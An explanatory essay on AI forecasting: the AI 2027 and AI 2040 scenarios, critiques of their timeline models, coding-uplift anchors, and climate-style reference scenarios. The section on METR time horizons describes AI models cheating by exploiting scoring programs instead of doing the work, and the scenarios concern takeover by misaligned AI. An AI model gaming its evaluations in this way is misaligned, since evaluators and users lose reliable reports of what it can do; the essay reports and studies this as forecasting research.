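The *AI 2027* website includes research supplements on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the goals of future AIs. The authors worked on the research and the story at the same time, rather than doing the research first, and people close to the project disagree about how much the research mattered.

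Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, compared the timelines work to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, done to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. Another commenter took this to mean that the supplements had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. Kokotajlo replied that Habryka's description was somewhat accurate but undersold the research. Habryka kept to his view and suggested that any author who disagreed was confused about where their own beliefs came from.

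The research influenced the scenario in different ways depending on the subject. Dean's estimates of computing power went straight into the scenario, which was easy because changing those numbers rarely affects the plot. For the AIs' goals, the authors chose the hypothesis they considered most likely from a list. The security work mostly confirmed that China could steal the model, and it shaped some decisions about cyberattacks. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, although Kokotajlo and Lifland could not remember whether it had changed the overall speed.

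The supplements had the least influence on the date. The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's own median, which rested on general arguments and a very crude early version of the timelines model. The published model came later and served mainly as a check. Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. So an error in the model does not by itself refute the date, and the model's precise-looking output lends it only modest support.

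### Keeping 2027 after the medians had moved

By the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028. The other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035, according to a note on the group's website reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The authors considered moving the whole story back by a year but decided against it because it would have taken a lot of extra work and hardly changed the story's implications.

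Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that it "would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible.

Few readers of a scenario also read the launch post. The scenario's own site explained the distinction in a footnote. Kokotajlo says he also explained it to a journalist, but The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted him predicting AIs better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Lifland told AXRP that readers focused on the date more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the title. The group added a clarification to its front page in November 2025,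 more than seven months after publication. A line under the title giving each author's median would have prevented much of the confusion and taken far less work than a rewrite.

The same problem could easily recur with *AI 2040*, in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2030 unless governments intervene. Hamamoto explains that 2030 was Larsen's median when the team began the project. Kokotajlo now expects things to go somewhat faster.

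### The objection that detail makes a scenario improbable

A story as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With fifty such claims, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

The claims in a good scenario are not independent, which helps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research speeds up roughly as the authors expect. If it does, each of the twenty claims has a 98% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 58% chance. Each claim is still 90% likely overall:

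0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

But the chance that all twenty are true is now much higher:

0.8 × 0.98²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58²⁰ ≈ 0.53, or 53%

A scenario can never be more probable than its least probable claim, even when its claims are strongly correlated. Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals it assigned to the AIs, so by that estimate the complete scenario is at most about 20% likely.

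Defenders of the method accept that each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written, but they argue that the detail is worth including because vague claims can hide a contradiction for years. Detailed claims can also be checked. For 2026, AI 2027 includes $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain, a 30% rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest in Washington. A reader can mark each of these right or wrong, whereas a statement that AI will become economically important would be true in almost any outcome.

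Lifland also pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step produces an unrealistic story. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, the best guess for any month is that nothing extraordinary happens. Over three years, though, the chance of no such event is 0.97³⁶, or about one in three. A writer who picks the best guess for all 36 months therefore ends up with an unusually quiet future. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few shocks, but recognised that each additional shock would have given critics an easy target.

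According to this reply, the exact path will almost certainly not happen, which is easy to forget while reading the scenario. The reply also gives no reason to plan for that path alone. The AI Futures Project warns of the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine, and Alexander's rewriting made these events very easy to imagine. Brookings (2020) also notes that people who base their planning on one scenario are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate and never re-examine it.

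*AI 2027* was also meant to provoke specific disagreement. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he hoped to inspire many others to write scenarios. Some did, and critics found real problems in the timelines model, but Lifland was disappointed that so little high-quality work had built on *AI 2027*, given the attention it received. Exposing contradictions and making claims checkable are therefore stronger reasons to write in detail than starting a debate.

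### Plan A: starting from the outcome

*AI 2040: Plan A* was planned around an outcome chosen from the start, in which the United States and China pause development before either has a superhuman coder. Its chapters run forwards, year by year from 2027 to 2040, but the events in them had to be ones that could lead to that pause. This approach is called backcasting, in which planners choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would produce it. RAND co-organised a workshop in June 2024 that applied backcasting to AI, and published the proceedings (RAND, 2025).

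Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains the rule used to keep the story from becoming pure wish-fulfilment. The United States makes only good decisions, because the plan is advice to the United States. Every other country pursues its own interests and tries to thwart the Americans when that helps it.

China therefore needs a reason to agree. In the story it fears social disruption and rogue AI as much as the Americans do, and it is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. In 2029 the two governments make a deal to declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it in the open. Progress pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and a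 careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

The scenario uses a delay of about ten years for three reasons. Arms control treaties tend to break down within a few decades. A country that had secretly kept a small share of its chips might develop a dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually put such an AI within reach of an ordinary university, and then no inspection regime could work. Alexander notes that the sudden rush to superintelligence in 2040 is a narrative choice, and that by then the world could wait much longer if it needed to.

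Hamamoto reports that five of the authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, compared with 25% to 50% for a race at nearly full speed. But whether to recommend the plan depends more on how much better things would go if governments adopted it. Lifland's median estimate is that humanity would have a 72% chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance under the race. On those figures, each percentage point of probability shifted from the race to Plan A would improve humanity's chances by almost half a point. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but the recommendation would hold even if they were far off.

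Mixing advice with prediction makes the scenario harder to read. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the drafts, complained that he could not tell which events the authors wanted people to aim for and which they had included for realism. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that many others had the same trouble. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two, but readers should not need a supplement to know whether a sentence is advice. Ngo also suggested removing the dates so that readers would concentrate on the substance. Zvi disagreed because he thought critics would then have dismissed the plan for having no dates. Zvi seems right, because the plan depends on inspections being ready before the technology is, and nobody can check that without dates.

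### Scenario scrutiny

The group presented the plan as a story partly to test it. In this method, which the group calls scenario scrutiny, the author of a policy proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and sees where the writing becomes difficult.

A US–China pause is much harder to agree on if neither side can verify that the other has stopped. When the authors reached the pause in Plan A, much of the technology needed for verification did not exist, so they went back and added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it. Writing the scene also changed what they thought governments should work on now.

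Other proposals fare worse. One is that governments should respond to automation by retraining workers, as they have before. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, the displaced staff retrain for manual jobs. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how long automated researchers take to build robots that can do them too. If the answer is a year or two, retraining has gained very little. A plan to "beat China" to AGI leaves out what the winner does with its one-year lead. The winner could sabotage the Chinese programme, try to buy China off or just enjoy the growth, and each choice leads to a different story.

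A narrower proposal can fail this test and still be useful. The group's example is a law making AI companies liable for harm. In the world of *AI 2027*, the law might prevent some reckless product launches, but it does nothing about a company that is afraid to stop because its rival is two months behind. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could fairly object that this is the wrong scenario for judging liability. The group accepts that objection and suggests that advocates of modest policies write a scenario in which their policy matters, then ask how likely the scenario is and how much they had to contrive the plot to make the policy matter.

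That last question matters because a determined writer can invent a world in which almost any policy succeeds. The group treats a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, and recommends challenging it with hard questions. These include what happens if AI turns out to be much harder to make safe, if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has enough time to build its own chip industry. A proposal that works in one scenario still has to work in others, so a department can test the same policy against each scenario in a contrasting set like the UK government's.

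## Putting a quantitative model behind the dates

Kokotajlo chose 2027 mostly by judgement, so a reader who disagrees has little to examine. A quantitative model calculates the date from inputs that people can check or change separately. In most models of when AI will automate coding, the inputs are a measured trend, a guess at the level it must reach for automation, and an assumption about the shape of the curve up to that level.

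### From a trend to a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a required level is:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the best AI has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours, and a forecaster thinks that full automation of coding requires 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is 667 times the present horizon, or 9.4 doublings, which would take about 38 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months and about 66 months if it doubles every 7. Both rates are defensible readings of METR's early data, which showed a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019–2025 and about half that for 2024–2025 alone.

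Some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last, which makes the curve superexponential. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the wait for n doublings is:

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

For 9.4 doublings this gives about 25 months. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher requirement, with waits in months.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
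|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 5.8 | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 9.4 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 12.7 | 89 | 51 | 30 |

Better measurement of today's AI would remove little of this spread. If the current horizon were 1.5 hours instead of 3, AI would need one more doubling, which would add 4 months to the middle row of the four-month column. Raising the requirement from one year of work to ten adds 13 months, and switching to the superexponential curve subtracts about as much.

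Real forecasters disagree by at least this much. In the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland put the requirement at ten years of human work, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Individual forecasters also revise their own estimates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would bring it forward another 14 months over 9.4 doublings.

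### titotal's critique of the original model

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon such a coder would need, with 45% of the weight on a superexponential curve, and then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. The other started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench and added time for each gap between that test and real work.

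In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. It mainly criticized the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whatever its present value, even if the starting point is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Titotal thought such a strange curve needed strong arguments and found the published ones weak.

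Titotal then ran the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier on the speed of AI research of about 0.6, which would mean that chatbots had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic had estimated that they sped researchers up by 3% to 30%. The write-up also didn't match the code. The team had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland said the fit had informed those dates.

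Finally, titotal drew six defensible curves extending METR's 11 data points. Superhuman coders arrived within a year on some curves, in about ten years on others, and never on one.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It agreed about the six curves. The backwards run had exposed a bug in the way the code filled in the multiplier between its starting value, about 1.1, and its value for a superhuman coder, 8.5. Halfway along, the code used the geometric mean of the two:

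√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1

Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which is the actual gain from AI:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

The bug made the model overestimate how much AI would help on the way to the superhuman coder, and it pushed the multiplier below 1 when the model was run backwards. Fixing it made the median date nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the team made a few small improvements of its own. Together, these changes moved the first method's median, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

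The team kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have given it more than 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Lifland adds that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which carry over from one project to another, unlike the specialised knowledge behind very short tasks.

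Titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable because, taken literally, it describes a task that would take a person infinite time. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Lifland measures a task by how long it takes people, so an infinite horizon requires only that AI can do whatever people can do, at a reasonable speed and cost. Other sceptics object that some tasks would be impossible for any AI. That may be true on a scale of intrinsic difficulty, but Lifland has not found a precise definition of such a scale.

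In reply to the objection about nanoseconds, the team said that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the date of the infinite horizon dependent on only two numbers, the present doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and there is little evidence for the second. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his estimates implied, he concluded that the curve was too steep at short horizons. The team found no better curve that was equally simple, so it kept this one, with a median shrinkage of 8% per doubling. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months with 10% shrinkage and after 50 months with 8%.

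Titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on a model this shaky. Lifland answered that they have to assume something about when AGI will arrive. Someone who starts a law degree without thinking about AGI has in effect assumed that it is far away. The corrections support titotal about the exact date, because a median that moves by 27 months after outsiders check the work cannot help anyone choose between 2027 and 2029. But a 30% chance by the end of 2027 would still matter to many plans, so the warning in *AI 2027* remains relevant even without its exact date.

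### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. According to the AI Futures Project, the new model put full coding automation three to five years later, in significant part because the team now expected AI to help less before that point.

The model simulates a feedback loop. More effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does a larger share of the coding. This speeds up research on algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute again. The simulation repeats the loop until AI can do all the coding, then continues towards superintelligence.

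The speed of the loop depends on how much extra research a company gets from extra code. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, and notes that the AI Futures Project assumes something similar for labour and computing power. For a researcher it is:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding. If β is one half and AI lets a researcher produce nine times as much code, output only triples, because √9 = 3. The formula is optimistic in allowing unlimited code to produce unlimited research even if nothing else improves. Kwa therefore also considers a more general formula in which the inputs can be poorer substitutes for each other, so a shortage of experiments or good ideas can cap progress no matter how much code there is.

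*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two corrections to the loop. Previously an improved algorithm took effect immediately, but the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The second correction removed a form of double counting. Today's trend in time horizons already includes some help from AI, so a modeller who attributes that trend to unaided human research will overestimate how much capability each gain in effective compute produces. Adding the help from AI then counts it twice and makes the forecast date too early.

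Nobody knows the right value for most of the parameters, so each author gives a range for every one. The computer draws one value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a forecast has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a single run using the medians gives a total of 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. The single run gives a lower total because it leaves out the chance of a long delay in either stage.

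The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. In August 2026, with Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. After such adjustments, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three used the same equations, so the spread of more than two years comes from their parameters and adjustments.

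### Anchoring the Automated Coder to the time horizon

The loop cannot produce a date for the Automated Coder without an estimate of how much effective compute it requires. At first the team based this estimate on METR's time horizon alone. METR has measured many models by the same basic method, so the series shows a trend in the skill that the Automated Coder needs. But it is unclear which horizon would let a company do without its engineers, and perhaps no finite horizon would. As the table showed, the estimate also depends heavily on whether the curve is superexponential.

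METR's time-horizon measurements became less reliable in 2026, because the best models could do most of the tasks and few long ones remained. If a model completes five of ten long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. If it completes nearly all of them, its 50% horizon lies beyond the longest task, and METR has to infer it from the slope of the fitted curve. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to establish how long they take a person, and a single attempt at a 2,000-hour task would occupy a programmer for a year.

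The results for leading models also depended on how METR scored cheating, where an AI exploits the scoring program instead of doing the work. For example, a model that does four long tasks properly, cheats on two and fails four would have a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those two tasks. Its 50% horizon would therefore be shorter than these tasks, longer than them or equal to them. None of the three rules is obviously right, because an AI that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, but a company could hardly rely on it to replace its engineers.

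*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes 50% horizons doubling roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, followed by a big jump at the start of 2026 that rested on an unreliable measurement. It also reports that AIs had completed very large software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, perhaps because they can test their work and keep trying. A single horizon for all software work hides the difference between these tasks and harder-to-check ones, and the harder-to-check work may be what keeps human engineers employed.

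### Anchoring to uplift and revenue

The team's preferred anchor is now coding uplift, here meaning how many times faster engineers at an AI company work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the team extrapolates uplift minus 1, the same correction that fixed the bug titotal found. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

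5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model needs one more step because the required uplift is not a direct input. Its inputs include today's uplift and its doubling time, which determine how quickly AI takes over harder coding tasks. The model then calculates the capability at which AI can do all of these tasks.

The main advantage of using uplift instead of time horizon as the anchor is that uncertainty about the required level affects the forecast less. The full model's median uplift for the Automated Coder is 32 rather than 20, but using 32 in the formula would add less than four months. Uncertainty about the present level matters much more. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With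 Kokotajlo's other values, a present uplift of 1.2 means a wait of 33 months, and a present uplift of 4 means 13 months.

The growth rate is uncertain for similar reasons. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because colleagues he trusts thought progress was slower. The first survey figure is also a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, the growth rate will still be right, but the starting level will be too high.

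Estimates based on records of finished work avoid the problem of self-reports but can overstate how much time AI saves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Epoch had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

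A reader of the August update asked how a speed-up of human programmers, however large, could show that a company no longer needs them. If AI does 95% of the work instantly, a team becomes 20 times faster, but its work still stops if the engineers leave. The team deals with this by setting the ceiling of its curve for automated coding above 100%, so that AI eventually masters every task instead of approaching full automation forever. That seems reasonable in the long run, but nobody can tell from past uplift data how long the last 5% will take. Halstead suspects that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill, in which case the uplift trend would slow just before the milestone.

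Revenue is the third anchor. The team relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. In the model, ECI rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the team can convert a guess at the revenue an Automated Coder would bring into a capability level and then a date. In an example with invented figures, a company that earns $50 billion a year and would need to earn $1 trillion must grow 20-fold, which takes 1.3 years at tenfold growth a year and nearly 1.9 years at fivefold.

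Companies already track revenue, and paying customers have more reason to judge usefulness carefully than employees answering a survey. But revenue can also rise because a company devotes more of its chips to customers or raises its margins, even if its AI hasn't improved. The team expects the recent tenfold growth to slow and uses a median of five to seven times a year. The required level of revenue is also a guess. In a comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a team member tentatively suggested watching whether revenue from AI coding was about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. That is a sensible marker, but cheap AI could replace engineers while bringing in far less revenue than they were paid.

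Lifland and colleagues combine the three anchors into one forecast, giving uplift the most weight. They were surprised that all three gave similar dates, and the agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies, because all the anchors feed the same model of effective compute and the same people chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit that they may have been biased, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. Despite the agreement between the anchors, they were still surprised in November 2026. They have since considered both wrong parameters and wrong model structure as explanations, but have reached no firm conclusion.

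### Models that start from computing power

In a compute-centred model, the modeller estimates how much training computation it would take to build an AI that can do a given share of human work, then projects spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress until the largest training run reaches that amount. If effective compute must grow 10,000-fold and it grows tenfold a year, it will take four years. At that rate, changing the estimated requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by a year.

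Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired many choices in the model behind *AI 2027*, combines the computing requirement with a model of economic growth. In it, AI takes over tasks across the economy, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. The AI Futures Model focuses on research inside AI companies and leaves out the automation of chip-making. Halstead roughly adjusts for this by capping the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of his runs. A growth model can calculate the effect of automating chip-making, but it needs many more assumptions about the economy.

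Sarma and colleagues see predictive value in the trends behind compute-centred models, because hardware economics drives the supply of computing power and investors are staking their own money on it. The weaker part of these models is the estimate of how much computing power transformative AI would need. Kokotajlo says that correcting some parameters he considers badly wrong in Davidson's model moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. He also disputed a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that put the cost of running such an AI eight to ten orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4. Observations of current AI can do little to settle a disagreement that large. The AI Futures approach is better grounded for forecasting a date within the next few years, because engineers' work with AI already provides evidence about how far automation has gone. Compute-centred models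 are more useful for asking what would happen if investment fell or chips ran short.

Neither approach covers much of how companies behave. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff co-wrote the original timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expects takeoff to be much slower than in the scenario. It argues that Anthropic's safety policy would probably lead it to slow down at certain levels of risk, and that Google is too large and too heavily regulated to move at OpenBrain's pace. The AI Futures Project leaves such decisions out because its dates are conditional on no major deliberate slowdown.

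## How climate and energy researchers use reference scenarios

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland put different numbers into the same equations, whereas climate and energy researchers more often run very different models on the same inputs. Their teams agree on a population projection, a rate of economic growth and a set of policies, and when the results disagree, they look for the cause in the models. They have done this for decades, and some researchers now want to copy the method for AI.

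### Four meanings of "baseline"

*The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) defines a reference scenario as one that analysts refer to when they evaluate ways of cutting emissions, which makes it "a central point of comparison in the analysis". This definition does not specify what governments do in the scenario, and people use the word "baseline" for at least four different assumptions about what they do.

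A no-policy baseline assumes that governments have no climate policy from the starting year onwards, but it keeps the effects of past policy, such as cheaper solar panels. A current-policy scenario keeps today's laws in force and adds no new ones. A stated-policy scenario also counts measures that governments have announced but not yet enacted, as far as modellers expect governments to follow through. In a best guess, the analyst predicts what governments will do, including which laws they will repeal.

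The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, publishes a reference case in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. This is roughly a current-policy scenario, which assumes that laws and regulations stay as they were on a cut-off date. The agency's *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which covers the next year or two, is a forecast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, publishes a Current Policies Scenario and a Stated Policies Scenario. In its 2025 outlook, oil demand keeps rising until 2050 under current policies but peaks around 2030 under stated policies. Two people could therefore cite "the IEA baseline" and disagree about whether oil demand will keep growing after 2030, because they mean different scenarios.

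The choice of baseline also changes how much a new policy appears to achieve. For example, suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. It has a law that closes coal plants, though its next government may repeal part of it, and it has announced but not passed a ban on new petrol cars. A minister proposes a cap of 60 million tonnes for 2040.

| Baseline | Emissions in 2040 without the cap | Cut credited to the cap |
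|---|---|---|
| No policy | 120 | 60 |
| Current policy | 90 | 30 |
| Stated policy | 70 | 10 |
| Best guess | 85 | 25 |

The cap is the same in every row, but its apparent effect varies sixfold. Its apparent cost varies too. Grant and colleagues warn that a no-policy baseline makes climate action look too expensive, because the cost of measures that existing laws already require is counted as part of the new policy's cost.

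They recommend choosing the baseline to suit the question. An analyst needs a no-policy baseline to find out what existing laws have achieved. The UN Environment Programme used one in 2019 and found that current policies would cut emissions in 2030 by only about 4 billion tonnes of CO₂. A government deciding whether to raise its target should compare the new target with the old one. Britain has already fixed its target in law, so its analysts can compare routes to net zero with one central route. A current-policy scenario still helps them put the differences between routes in context. If one route costs £20 billion more than another, it helps to know that both cost about £200 billion more than continuing current policies.

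Readers still have to check what each label covers. Grant and colleagues' definition of a current-policy scenario includes planned policies, while the definition used for the latest climate scenarios includes only policies that governments are already implementing. Grant and colleagues would drop the term "business as usual" because every future now involves upheaval from either climate policy or climate change. A more practical reason to drop it is that readers can't tell which of the four assumptions it refers to.

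Most of these scenarios also leave out the damage that warming does to the economy. In one widely used baseline, the world warms by 5°C by 2100 with no effect on economic growth. Modellers leave the damage out because other researchers use the scenarios to calculate it, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. But anyone who quotes the cost of cutting emissions against such a baseline should add that the baseline excludes climate damage.

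### From storylines to temperatures

Climate researchers start with five storylines about society, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Each has its own projections of population, economic output and urbanisation. According to Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, they differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate.

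| Pathway | Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Moderate to hard | Moderate to hard |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Easier | Hard |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easier |

Each Representative Concentration Pathway (RCP) gives the amount of greenhouse gas in the air year by year. Its number is the extra energy that the atmosphere traps by 2100, in watts per square metre. The original four were 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. A scenario with a combined name, such as SSP5-8.5, pairs the society described in SSP5 with emissions high enough to reach 8.5 watts per square metre.

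An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy, energy and land use with a simple climate model. A team enters a storyline's economic growth and population, adds a temperature target or a set of policies, and the model calculates emissions up to 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies mainly on models that calculate the cheapest way to meet the target. Researchers then adjust the emissions so that they continue from the historical record, and climate centres feed them into much larger models of the atmosphere, oceans and land. Finally, other researchers use the resulting temperatures and rainfall to estimate the effects on harvests or flooding.

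Very different societies can produce similar emissions, so researchers can reuse one climate run with several storylines. A study of flood deaths could combine the same rainfall projections with the poor, divided world of SSP3 and then with the richer world of SSP5. Reusing runs saves a lot of supercomputer time, which is the main limit on how many scenarios climate centres can run.

The IPCC used to commission its own reference scenarios, including forty for a report in 2000. At a workshop in 2005, critics objected that both creating and assessing scenarios gave it a conflict of interest. The IPCC handed the work to the research community, which produced the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) and later the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs).

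### Why teams share their inputs

*Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) describes how model intercomparison projects work. The organisers first write a protocol that sets out the research question, the scenarios each team must run and the variables it must report. The teams run their models and submit the results to a common database. The organisers analyse the results, publish papers and then release the data. Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum published its first study in 1977, and by the paper's count, about 70% of the scenarios in the IPCC's last major assessment came from intercomparison projects.

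A small invented example shows what a protocol adds. Team A projects annual emissions of 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2050, and Team B projects 27 billion. Team A assumed 10 billion people and its model gave 4 tonnes each. Team B assumed 9 billion people and its model gave 3 tonnes each. If both teams have to assume 9 billion people, the results become:

Team A: 9 × 4 = 36 billion tonnes

Team B: 9 × 3 = 27 billion tonnes

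Different population assumptions accounted for 4 billion tonnes of the original 13-billion-tonne gap, and the models accounted for the other 9 billion. The split depends a little on the shared population value. If the protocol had set it at 10 billion people, the models would have accounted for 10 billion tonnes. The remaining gap also includes the effects of every assumption that the protocol let the teams choose. If Team A expects solar panels to stay expensive, the next protocol can also set a shared panel price, and researchers can measure how much of the 9 billion tonnes disappears.

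The same logic works when researchers keep the model and change the inputs. The IPCC compared two routes to 1.5°C, and the route through an SSP1 world cost considerably less than the route through a less cooperative SSP2 world. Both routes came from the same model, so the model could not have caused the difference. However, the SSP2 route also relied heavily on renewable energy, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra cost came from the less cooperative world.

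Organisers also have to decide which inputs to fix for every model. In earlier rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres around the world run the same experiments, every model used the same concentration of CO₂. Nobody knows exactly how much of the CO₂ that people emit will stay in the air, and using a shared concentration hid that uncertainty. For CMIP7, the latest round, most models will start from emissions and calculate the concentration themselves. Centres will also run one scenario with a shared concentration, to measure how much this calculation adds to the spread in results.

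An error in shared inputs affects every model at once. In the scenarios that the IPCC last assessed, most population assumptions for 2100 clustered just above 9 billion, while the United Nations' median projection at the time was nearly 11 billion. If that projection is right, twenty models could give similar emissions estimates that are all too low. Agreement under a protocol is evidence about the models, but the inputs still need a separate check.

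### The common database and its checks

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, hosts the main scenario databases. Every team reports the same variables in the same units, and many projects then compare the early years of each submission with historical statistics. They also look for impossible near-term changes, such as a wave of new nuclear plants that nobody has begun to plan, and check the arithmetic, for instance whether the energy from each source adds up to the reported total.

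For the IPCC's last assessment, modelling teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed vetting. IPCC experts then adjusted these scenarios to start from the same emissions values, estimated emissions of any missing gases, and used simple climate models to group the scenarios by projected warming.

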